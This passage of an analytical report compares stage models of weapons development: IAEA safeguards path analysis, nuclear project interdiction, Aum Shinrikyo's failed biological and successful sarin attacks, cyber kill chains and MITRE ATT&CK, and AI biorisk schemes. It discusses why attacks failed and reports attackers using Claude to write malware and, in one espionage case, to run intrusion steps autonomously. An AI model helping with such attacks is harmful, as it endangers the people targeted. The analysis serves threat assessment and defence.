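The weak point of the example is the 60% chance of finding a hidden plant. Inspectors can calculate detection probabilities for declared sites from their sampling plans and measurements, but an undeclared plant could be anywhere in the country, and nobody knows in advance which clue would reveal it. Listner and colleagues call estimating this probability an unsolved task. They still want a number, because without one the Agency has no explicit way to justify how it divides its budget between known and unknown sites. They consider four ways to get it.

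The simplest method is analogy. If a full set of measures misses 10% of violations at declared sites, analysts assume that a full set of measures against undeclared sites also misses 10%. This is easy to apply but almost impossible to validate.

A Bayesian method starts with the probability that the state is engaged in a secret activity and updates it as clues come in. Somebody has to supply the starting probability, and to avoid discrimination the Agency would have to use the same one for every state, which the paper admits hardly reflects reality.

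Analysts could instead count past cases and divide the number of undetected violations by the total. But there are very few cases to count, and the undetected ones are missing from the record, as with terrorist plots.

The last option is to estimate the errors in each of the five phases of intelligence work, from planning to dissemination, and combine them. If each phase independently had a 10% chance of losing the vital clue, the whole process would miss it 41% of the time. This method could show the Agency where its analysis needs work, but someone still has to estimate the five error rates.

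So the game is more useful for showing how a state might respond to a change in inspections than for proving that a set of inspections is enough. It makes the assumption about undeclared plants explicit, but that assumption is still a guess.

### How long would it take?

In the IAEA's method, the time a path would take also affects whether it counts and how much attention it receives. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016), in a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence. They found that estimates of this time can be very uncertain and open to bias, which could make safeguards less effective and less efficient.

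Small differences in the time estimated for each step add up along a path. If a path has three consecutive steps and each could take 6 to 12 months, the total is between 18 and 36 months, so two careful teams could put the same state on different sides of a two-year limit. Bytchkov and Cooley also warn that the result depends on each evaluation group's judgement of what a state can do and how quickly it could develop a skill it lacks.

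The Agency has responded by standardising the estimates. Its project to make its analyses more consistent ran from 2019 to 2023. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the revised procedure. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the Agency define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing a significant quantity of material. Evaluation groups now classify each path as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). The Agency sets a coverage goal for each path, with higher goals for short paths and for those that involve sensitive material or processes. It then sets a performance target for each technical objective so that the targets together meet the coverage goals.

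Evaluation groups now use a software tool to analyse paths and apply the coverage goals in a standard way, according to *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at the Agency and at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The tool also gives the minimum frequency and intensity of safeguards measures that would meet a group's targets.

Standard times make two groups more likely to give the same answer for the same state, but that answer can still be wrong. If the model facility is too slow or too fast, the error affects every state, although one shared assumption is easier to find and correct than dozens of separate judgements. Kim and colleagues called replacing human judgement with algorithms contentious and wanted evidence before anyone settled the matter. In the Agency's procedure, people still assess a state's capabilities, and several levels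 of management review the resulting plan.

### Different treatment or discrimination?

A method that produces a different inspection plan for each state can raise suspicions of bias. Several governments questioned the concept at the Board's meetings in 2013. Some doubted the objectivity of the six "State-specific factors" the Agency considers, which include how well a state cooperates and how capable its own nuclear accounting authority is. Russia still does not accept that the matter is settled. In a statement for the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, published by its UN mission, it called the state-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the Board has considered a full report and taken a decision. Russian experts nevertheless helped develop the revised method.

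The Agency replies that path analysis assesses a state's technical capability, not its intentions. The Agency applies the same procedures to all states with the same type of agreement, and the concept gives neither the Agency nor the state new rights or obligations. The IAEA says coverage goals allow it to "differentiate between States without discrimination." A state with an enrichment plant, for example, has shorter paths than a state with none, so it gets more inspections. Under the 1971 text, the Agency already had to concentrate on the stages closest to weapons material.

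This is a good answer to the complaint that inspections differ from one state to another, but a weaker one to the complaint that outsiders can't check why. The plans are internal, and according to Bytchkov and Cooley even the state concerned does not see its own. The Agency consults each state about inspections on its territory, but other governments cannot confirm that two similar countries received similar treatment. A formula also cannot remove judgement from all the inputs. In *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, Cooley and Moran considered numerical scores for the six factors and concluded that the factors could not be meaningfully quantified. They add that the factors are not for grading states, and that poor cooperation does not change a state's possible paths.

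### How many states it covers

The number of states with a tailored approach rose from 53 in 2014 to 132 at the end of 2019. By 30 June 2025, the Agency had used the revised method for only 45 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force. All 45 had an Additional Protocol and the Agency's "broader conclusion", a finding that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. For almost all of them, the expected number of field activities per year stayed the same or fell. The Agency is still adapting the method for states without the broader conclusion, including those with no Additional Protocol, where inspectors have less access to look for hidden steps.

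According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board in June, 75 states now have the broader conclusion, and the Agency is still evaluating another 63 that have both agreements in force. The EU supports the State-level concept and asked for more information as the work continues. It also said that inspectors lacked the access they needed to verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared, because Iran had not cooperated.

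## How do state programmes differ from non-state plots?

Analysts usually model a state's weapons programme as a political decision followed by a long industrial project, and a terrorist plot as a series of hurdles facing a small group that has already decided to attack. They therefore mainly ask how long a state's programme would take and whether a terrorist plot could succeed at all.

| | State programme | Non-state plot |
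|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A government considers having the weapon | A group or individual already wants to attack |
| Order of work | Many tasks in parallel | A few people, mostly one task at a time, with many repeats |
| Main limits | Political decision, industry, time | Skill, secrecy, money |
| End point | A first weapon or small batch | Release on a target |
| Signs for outsiders | Plants, imports and military links, over years | Purchases, accidents, informers, neighbours' complaints |
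| Ways to stop it | Alliances, sanctions, embargoes, sabotage, air strikes | Supplier checks, police inquiries, arrests |

The state column describes nuclear programmes, which most of this research is about. State biological programmes fall between those and non-state plots. They also need a government's decision, but most have been small, so a schedule of industrial tasks describes them less well.

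### Exploration, pursuit and acquisition

Political scientists divide nuclear programmes into stages by how far the government has committed itself. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) uses a data set with three stages. A state explores when its government seriously considers nuclear weapons, pursues when it makes an active effort to build them, and acquires when it has a finished weapon. All other states count as not interested, however advanced their nuclear industry.

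Singh and Way tested explanations for proliferation partly with hazard models. These estimate the chance that a state enters a stage in a given year if it has not done so already. If that chance is a constant h, the probability of entering the stage within t years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

Suppose a threatened state without allies has a 4% chance each year of starting to pursue a bomb, and a powerful ally's promise of protection halves that chance. The promise then lowers the probability that the state starts within 20 years from 56% to 33%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a small yearly difference accumulates.

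Historically, nuclear proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great power's security guarantee and weak ties to the world economy. Development affects what a state can build, while the other three mostly affect whether it wants the bomb. An ally can therefore try to reduce that desire by offering a guarantee before there is any plant to inspect. But the associations don't prove cause, because a government that has already decided against the bomb may be more willing to rely on an ally, which would make the guarantee look more effective than it is.

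Few states are at any of these stages in a given year, so forecasters have little data for testing their models. PNNL, a US government laboratory, addressed this by "back-casting". It used its model and data from past years to estimate how inclined each state was towards proliferation at the time, then compared the estimates with Singh and Way's categories. PNNL acknowledged that its final models were not perfectly calibrated. The test also assumes the categories are correct, although they depend on someone's judgement of when each stage began.

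That judgement can be difficult. In the codebook for another data set, Jo and Gartzke date a suspected programme from the year a state's nuclear activities noticeably increase. They record no programme for Egypt because its ambitions of the 1950s and 1960s came to nothing when it failed to obtain large reactors. A researcher who counts serious interest as a stage could reasonably place Egypt at exploration.

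States at the same stage can also behave very differently. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) identifies four strategies: hedging by keeping the option open, sprinting for a weapon, hiding the work, and pursuing a weapon under the protection of a powerful state. Narang argues that each strategy has weak points that outsiders can exploit. For example, exposure is a greater threat to a state hiding its work than to one sprinting in the open.

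### The programme as a schedule

Once a government has committed itself, its programme resembles any other large construction project. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) uses ordinary project-management methods to model an imaginary state secretly building its first small batch of weapons. The model has about 200 tasks and 600 links between them. A link usually means that one task can't start until another has finished. Tasks that don't depend on each other can run in parallel.

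The length of the project is the length of its longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path. If d is the duration of each task on a path, the completion time T is

T = max over all paths of (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The paths in the IAEA's acquisition path analysis are alternatives, so the shortest is usually the most attractive. In a project network, however, the state has to finish every chain, and the longest one, called the critical path, sets the completion date. A task off the critical path has slack, which is the time it can slip without delaying the project.

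In the model, the state picks one of three technologies for producing nuclear material and skips the tasks that belong to the other two. It can also shorten a task, down to a minimum time, by spending more on labour, energy and materials.

With a budget of $190 million, the imaginary state took 338 weeks, or about six and a half years. Doubling all its resources cut this to 260 weeks. These are the shortest times for a well-managed project, and Harney and colleagues expected a less efficient state to take longer. The budget looks low compared with OTA's estimate for a large clandestine programme, though the two programmes differ.

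Getting the nuclear material from outside saved the state only 52 weeks, cutting the schedule from 260 weeks to 208. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) explains why. In the 260-week schedule, only about 68 weeks of work remain once the state has produced its material, but it has already spent some 140 weeks preparing to use that material while production was under way. A state that buys the material still has to do this preparation. Obtaining the material may be the hardest part of a nuclear programme, as OTA thought, without taking up most of the time.

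### What delaying a task does

Brown and colleagues used the network to work out which tasks outsiders should delay. An embargo might delay a task, and so might sabotage or an air strike. The outsiders have a limited budget and move first. The state sees what they have done and rearranges its work to finish as early as it can. If x is the set of delays and y the state's revised plan, the problem is

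max over x, min over y of T(x, y)

Delaying a task off the critical path can hold up a project more than delaying any task on it. Military planners who saw the problem tended to assume that the best target was the critical task that could be delayed longest, but Brown and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Five tasks of four weeks each lie on the critical path, and outsiders can delay any one of them by two weeks. A sixth task takes 12 weeks and runs alongside three of the others, with two weeks of slack. Outsiders can delay it by six weeks, which uses up the slack and holds up the project by four weeks, compared with two weeks for delaying any critical task.

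The same arithmetic limits how much time AI could save a state. If AI halved the time needed for the three critical tasks that run alongside the sixth, that branch would take six weeks less, but the project would finish only two weeks earlier because the sixth task would become critical. Speeding up a task that already has slack would not shorten the project, though it might free people for other tasks.

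In the full case study, outsiders who delayed the two best-chosen tasks could lengthen the project from 260 weeks to 348, even though the state knew which tasks they had chosen and adjusted its plan. If the state didn't notice, the project took 356 weeks, so secrecy added only eight weeks to the delay. One kind of task appeared in all three production technologies, so the state could not avoid it by switching technologies, and every good plan the software found for delaying the project included it.

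These results depend on the analysts' assumptions about how long each delay would last. The model also fixes every task's duration in advance. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) treats durations as uncertain and looks for the delays that most increase the expected completion time. Uncertainty matters because work that depends on several parallel tasks has to wait for the last one to finish. Suppose two parallel tasks are each equally likely to take 10 or 20 weeks. Each takes 15 weeks on average, but the average wait for both is 17.5 weeks. A schedule built from average durations is therefore too optimistic, and no one can be sure beforehand which path will be critical.

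### Aum Shinrikyo's biological failure

No comparable network exists for terrorist plots, and analysts rely heavily on one case, Aum Shinrikyo. The group began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the 1980s and by 1995 had become an apocalyptic cult with about 10,000 members in Japan. It had millions of dollars to spend on weapons and several scientists among its leaders. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult's nuclear ambitions hardly got beyond buying land in Australia to search for uranium. Its biological and chemical programmes went much further.

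Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They interviewed former members, some on death row, and withheld technical details. The evidence has gaps because the prison interviews lasted an hour at most, the researchers could not record them, and the head of the biological programme would not talk.

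The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to biological weapons after his party failed badly in the 1990 parliamentary election. The cult chose botulinum toxin because a follower had described it as the strongest poison. It then obtained bacteria it believed were the right kind, produced large volumes of liquid and sprayed it from trucks near government buildings, military bases and an airport. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax, which also caused no known human casualties.

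Aum therefore attempted almost every stage of the generic chain. But Bleek thinks it most likely failed at acquisition and never had a dangerous strain of either organism. It had avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably for fear that an attack could be traced. Production also had problems, including contamination. A member who fell into a production tank and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning. The cult saw such warnings, and its animal tests were mostly negative, but it still went on to the next stage.

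Danzig and colleagues list five possible causes of Aum's botulinum failure, spanning acquisition, production, processing, storage and dissemination. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that any one of several problems would probably have been enough to cause it. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would have struggled to grow it, and its members would probably have exposed themselves. Its spraying equipment was also poor. Identifying a single stage that stopped Aum can therefore be misleading, because removing that one obstacle would probably not have led to a successful attack.

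### Why the chemical programme got further

Aum made the nerve agent sarin in a laboratory and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Danzig and colleagues count 13 deaths in Tokyo (other counts give 12) and about 6,000 people treated in hospital. In the second edition of their study, they corrected an earlier finding that the cult's factory had produced a small amount of sarin. They concluded that Aum had made a considerable quantity in the laboratory but had never produced any in the factory. Asahara's doctor, one of the insiders, believed that the cult would have managed factory production within a few more years.

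The difference was partly one of skill. At the study's launch in 2011, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's people were also better suited to the chemical programme. Its leading biologist had trained on viruses but was trying to grow bacteria, while one of its chemists had a master's degree in chemistry. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) adds that the cult could buy what it needed for the chemical work on the open market. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes a newspaper column saying that no Japanese law then specifically banned making poison gas.

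Danzig and colleagues say that chemical weapons are likely to be more accessible than biological weapons to groups that want to kill many people, for reasons they call complex. This does not mean that chemical weapons are always easier. A cult with an experienced bacteriologist and no good chemist might have had more success with biological weapons. Dissemination was difficult in both the chemical and biological programmes.

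### What the case does to a simple chain

Aum kept returning to earlier stages. It tried botulinum toxin in 1990, turned to anthrax, then went back to botulinum toxin in 1993, and it worked on chemical weapons at the same time. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their efforts. A chain of stages for a single weapon would show several failures, although the group as a whole was getting closer to a weapon that worked.

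Persistence can raise the chance of success considerably. Five independent attempts, each with a 20% chance, give a 67% chance of at least one success. But Aum's attempts were not independent, because the cult repeated the same mistake in acquisition. A group that doesn't know why it failed may gain little from trying again. Switching to a different weapon, which required skills the cult had, helped more than repeating the biological work.

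Secrecy affected every stage of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes. About a dozen leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves, which kept the plans secret but cut the programmes off from other members' skills. This trade-off is less severe for a state, because it can employ thousands of specialists and still keep its weapons work secret. Aum's leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

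Police could disrupt the work without discovering a weapon. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Delay slows a state's project, but a plotter who is waiting or starting again also has more chances to make a mistake or attract attention. Fox News quoted the study's conclusion that terrorists need time for trial and error, and that trial and error bring risk.

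### Are AI companies watching the wrong attacker?

AI companies have to decide which of these actors to test for. In their *Time* article *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that the companies and their advisers focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank. They welcome the attention to pandemics but say this focus leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously neglected.

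They also argue that a test about viruses can't replace tests about other weapons, because the technical steps differ. Some companies publish results on whether a model could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or improvised explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson add that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a system that reacts only to pandemic risks could miss an early warning.

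Hersman and Nelson suggest that genuine concern and fear of legal liability lie behind the companies' safety commitments, but this guess about motives doesn't explain why a company would focus on a lone person with a virus rather than a group with a nerve agent. Stage models offer a more specific explanation. A contagious agent can keep spreading after its release, so an attacker might do great harm without large-scale production. A lone attacker also lacks the most skills and may therefore gain the most from a chatbot. NTI (2025), a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, similarly describes Anthropic's concern as help for an individual with a basic technical background. CNAS (2024) considers states unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, which is a reason to worry less about states.

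Aum's history supports Hersman and Nelson's argument about organised groups and chemical weapons. A test designed around one person making a virus would match neither the cult nor the weapon it killed people with. Their case on states is less developed, because the article doesn't show how much a government with its own experts would gain from AI. For a nuclear programme, the gain depends on whether AI speeds up work on the critical path. A useful test for states would therefore have to measure how much time AI saves specialists, which a test of novices can't do.

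Hersman and Nelson want governments and companies to share information through partnerships staffed by people with security clearances. Companies lack classified intelligence about groups and states, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni doubts that this will ever happen. He is also sceptical about every attacker in the debate, as he thinks an angry loner would choose a gun and a state could use older biological agents without AI.

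Mauroni relies on five requirements that Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons scholar, set out in 2005: getting the right strain, handling it, growing it properly, storing it and scaling up production, and dispersing it. He grants that an unrestricted AI model could help with the middle three but considers the first and last to be big obstacles. Aum had serious trouble with both, but it also had trouble with the middle steps, so help there would have had some value to a group that already had a suitable strain.

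He also challenges people who warn about terrorist groups to name one that has such aims today. Governments should look for specific groups, but failing to name one is weak evidence that none exists. Police took samples near an Aum building in 1993 after neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody tested them until after the attack in Tokyo.

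## What do cyber kill chains add?

Cyber security specialists have a steady supply of attacks to analyze and compare, which analysts of cases like Aum Shinrikyo lack. They often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, an ordered list of phases, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop the attack. They also use a much larger catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. Researchers who study AI and biological misuse have started to borrow from both.

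### Seven phases and one broken link

The term "kill chain" comes from the US military, which used it to plan its own attacks in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted the idea to describe intruders' attacks on a computer network. It focused on well-funded intruders who spend years trying to steal secrets from their targets, and divided an intrusion into seven phases.

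1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packages malicious software in something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, through a software flaw or a user's mistake.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting way in, known as a backdoor.
6. Command and control: the infected computer contacts the intruder, who can now steer it.
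7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came to do, usually copying data.

Weaponization and delivery mean much the same in the cyber kill chain as they do for weapons, but they come earlier. Delivery is the last stage of the generic weapons chain but the third of the seven cyber stages, so a defender who misses a malicious email still has four stages in which to stop the intruder.

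Hutchins and colleagues' central claim is that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, because the intruder has to complete every phase. They concluded that intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to the usual view. This is true of a single attempt, but these intruders keep trying, and a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 92% chance of at least one success over 50 independent attempts.

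The argument therefore depends on defenders learning from each attempt. Intruders reuse tools and servers because replacing everything each time would cost too much, and defenders can recognise the reused parts. In March 2009, Lockheed Martin's staff caught a malicious email about an aerospace conference and a similar one the next day. A third email came less than three weeks later, with a new sender, new recipients and a different subject, and it exploited a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders knew about. But the intruders had reused the backdoor from the first two emails and an internet address from the second, so the defenders blocked the attack.

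This is one success, reported by the company that achieved it, but it shows how the method works. Hutchins and colleagues wanted defences at as many phases as possible, and the case also shows that the slogan about one mitigation is not advice to rely on one barrier. Their grid had the seven phases down the side and six responses across the top, such as detecting, denying and deceiving, so that a company could see the gaps in its defences. They also wanted analysts to work out what a blocked attack would have done next, since the same hidden software might later arrive by another route.

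### Criticisms of the chain

Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* objects that the early phases happen out of defenders' sight and beyond their influence. The 2009 case partly answers this objection. The first two emails contained documents copied from the conference organiser's website, which revealed some of the intruders' research, and all three attachments used the same encryption method. The defenders learned about the early phases too late to interrupt them, but could still use the evidence against the next attempt.

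A second criticism is that the chain assumes the attacker is an outsider using malicious software. Microsoft lists insiders and attacks without such software among the chain's common weak points, and ISACA's *Taking Security Strategy to the Next Level* adds that attackers may skip or combine steps. A 2011 case at Lockheed Martin partly answers this criticism. According to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013), the company credited the method with stopping an intruder who was using valid login details, although the company's head of cyber security admitted that "we almost missed it." The intruder was only posing as a member of staff, so the case is limited evidence of how the method would work against a real employee who turns against the company.

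The insider problem also applies to biological and chemical weapons. Someone whose job gives them access to a dangerous agent can skip the acquisition stage, so checks on buyers would not catch them.

Critics also say the chain has too little detail about what happens once an intruder is inside. The seventh phase covers everything from exploring the network to stealing data. *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) proposes adding to the model. Dark Reading's *Reactive or Proactive?* recommends keeping the principle but changing the stages to suit the threat, and *Breaking Cyber Kill Chains* (Ranum, 2014) defends the chain as a useful framework for reasoning about security. These are good replies, but accepting them means giving up the idea that one sequence fits every attack.

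### A catalogue without a fixed order

MITRE, a non-profit American research corporation, began the ATT&CK catalogue in 2013 for exercises on part of its own network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed the same names for the intruders' actions. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains that the catalogue separates attackers' aims from their means. A tactic is the aim of an action, such as keeping access to a network. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a procedure is the exact form of a technique that a particular group has used.

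The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. The October version for company networks, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 227 techniques under 15 tactics, plus 479 more specific sub-techniques.

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls ATT&CK complementary to the Lockheed Martin chain. The chain puts broad phases in order, while ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order and an intrusion need not include them all. A technique can also belong to several tactics. For example, an intruder may schedule a task on a computer to keep access or to gain more powerful permissions. A simple chain would have to list this technique twice or record only one of its uses.

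The catalogue draws mainly on public reports of real attacks, and defenders should not try to block everything it lists. Strom and colleagues call complete coverage unrealistic and warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. They give the example of a routine command for checking a computer's network settings. Both intruders and technicians use it, so an alarm every time it ran would be useless. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* mention a case study in which high coverage of techniques hid gaps in what defenders could detect.

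### What 832 banned accounts revealed

The AI company Anthropic has used ATT&CK to study how attackers misuse its Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to the ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics in the version they used.

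Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to write malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a network (lateral movement). Over the year, use shifted towards work inside networks. Searches for valid accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% from the first half to the second, while help with deceptive emails fell by 8.6%.

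Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The usual risk formula multiplies its factors, so one zero makes the result zero. Anthropic added the parts instead because it wanted to notice a user who had built working malware even if there was no known victim. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

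The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were weak guides. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether they used a chat window or a coding tool also made no difference.

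High-risk users differed from others in the stages of an attack where they used AI. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement averaged a risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this gap may be circular, because the scoring gives such activities a high risk weight. Guru and colleagues expect the difference to fade as more users use AI inside networks. They think the lasting difference will be orchestration, meaning whether the attacker has built a system that lets the AI link the phases of an attack and carry them out with little human involvement.

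The main example is a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many, and several low-risk users used more. Claude ran commands and made tactical decisions itself, and people stepped in at only a few points. ATT&CK had entries for many of the individual actions but none for running the whole sequence autonomously.

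One group is a narrow basis for a general rule, but later reports are consistent with it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intruders using AI agent frameworks to work at machine speed. Geller's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026) reports a warning from the security company CrowdStrike that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous within a year. Anthropic also discussed the gap in the catalogue with MITRE, which added AI-enabled techniques in October 2026.

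The percentages also do not describe all attackers, because Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that the most capable attackers may avoid those models for that reason.

### Borrowing the matrix for biology

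Some researchers have kept the kill chain's name, as in a six-stage biothreat kill chain from 2026. Others have borrowed the structure of ATT&CK. *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) catalogues ways AI could contribute to biological misuse. It is modelled on ATT&CK and on ATLAS, a MITRE catalogue of attacks on AI systems (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

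BioVeil has 10 tactics and 22 techniques. The tactics are reconnaissance, ideation, knowledge extraction, experimental design, experimental protocol, scale-up, evasion, automation, deployment and post-event operations. Each technique has an identifier, a definition, the stage or stages where it might appear, and possible safeguards. Provatas and colleagues chose this layout because older schemes sort threats by pathogen, by access to materials or by legal category. Those schemes suit controls on dangerous organisms, but AI changes what people can plan and work out before they have an organism.

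The common vocabulary would let two laboratories testing different AI systems report their findings under the same headings. It would also help settle whether a question about past releases counts as planning or delivery, because an analyst can record the means (gathering information) separately from the aim (deployment).

Some techniques also recur at different stages. Provatas and colleagues give the example of dividing a large goal into smaller tasks, which can help both in forming an idea and in writing a protocol. A reviewer who looks for this technique at only one of those stages would miss it at the other.

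Linking safeguards to stages is useful for chemical weapons as well. BioVeil covers only biology, but a chemical version could use the same layout and list controls on precursor chemicals under acquisition. It would need a different list of tactics, because BioVeil has no separate heading for acquisition, formulation or weaponization. About half of BioVeil's headings concern information and planning, which makes sense in a catalogue of what AI might help with, but the number of headings doesn't show where an attacker would find the work hardest. BioVeil also mixes stages with ways of working, such as automation, which could happen at almost any stage.

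### What biology cannot borrow

ATT&CK is useful because it is based on a record of real attacks, and biology has no comparable record. If Anthropic's accounts were a random sample of attackers, the share who used AI for lateral movement, 6.5%, would have a margin of error of less than two percentage points. If an analyst had only ten biological plots and one involved a certain technique, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. BioVeil's entries therefore depend far more than ATT&CK's do on researchers' judgement of what misuse would look like.

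Failed biological attacks are also harder to learn from than failed cyber attacks. Lockheed Martin's analysts had the complete contents of three attempts within three weeks. The authorities never noticed Aum's botulinum spraying, so they had nothing to analyse. Defenders can examine a blocked email, but a failed biological release may leave no victims and no reason to take samples.

Biological and chemical attacks are also harder to repeat than cyber intrusions. Intruders can send the same backdoor a thousand times with almost no extra effort, so the Lockheed Martin chain has no production stage. Someone making a biological or chemical agent has to produce more of it for each large attack, and may be injured or caught in the process. This gives defenders an advantage that network defenders lack, because an attacker who can make only a few attempts has fewer chances to find a gap. But defenders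 also see fewer attempts, so they have little chance to learn from them, and the argument made by Hutchins and colleagues depends on that learning.

The physical work also limits what an AI company can measure. The company's logs record the attack itself when Claude moves through a network, but only a question when someone asks Claude about growing bacteria. The company may never learn whether that person owns any equipment. Anthropic could sort the few known cases of biological misuse by stage, as it did with the cyber accounts, but that would show only what people asked about, not how far they got.

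## How do the stage schemes used for AI risk compare?

The schemes that AI developers and researchers use share roughly the same central stages, which are forming an idea, obtaining material, making an agent and releasing it. They differ on what comes before and after these stages, whether designing or altering the agent is a separate stage, and where secrecy fits. As a result, "uplift at stage two" can refer to different activities in different reports.

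### Eight schemes side by side

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download, divides the making of a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The term "magnification" is easier to understand alongside Walsh's five-step biorisk chain of ideation, acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery, to which he matched the tasks in OpenAI's earlier experiment. On that reading, magnification means making the agent in quantity, and formulation covers all the work of turning it into a usable weapon.

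Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. The lab attributes them to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and to the International AI Safety Report. It must have meant the report's first edition, because it finished its tests in July 2025. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, narrowed its scope to emerging risks. A legal blog's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes the biological and chemical findings by type of help, such as producing laboratory instructions and troubleshooting experiments. Those types can each apply to several of the six stages, so the lab's attribution is weak evidence that the current report uses the same scheme.

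At least three different lists are called the "biorisk chain". Walsh's has five steps. The version in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has six and comes from a 2020 paper by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* has seven, building on the same paper and drawing on a 2023 report by Nelson and Sophie Rose. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose warned that without a calibrated understanding, people could either overstate the threat from AI and biology or overlook it.

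*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* derives a six-stage kill chain from OpenAI's five stages and checks it against two other pathway models. The table also includes Batalis's two phases, from CSET, and the nine categories that Ackerman and colleagues use for bacterial weapons. Any number beside a stage is its position in its own scheme. A dash means that the scheme has no separate stage for that work.

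| Scheme | Deciding and planning | Designing or altering the agent | Acquisition | Production | Formulation and weaponization | Dissemination | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 Ideation | – | 2 Acquisition | 3 Magnification | 4 Formulation | 5 Release | – |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 1 Ideation | 2 Design | 3 Acquisition | 4 Build | 4 Build | 5 Release | 6 Amplification |
| Batalis (CSET) | Planning phase | Planning phase | Physical phase | Physical phase | Physical phase | Physical phase | – |
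| Biorisk chain, five steps (Walsh) | 1 Ideation | – | 2 Acquisition | 3 Production | 4 Weaponization | 5 Delivery | – |
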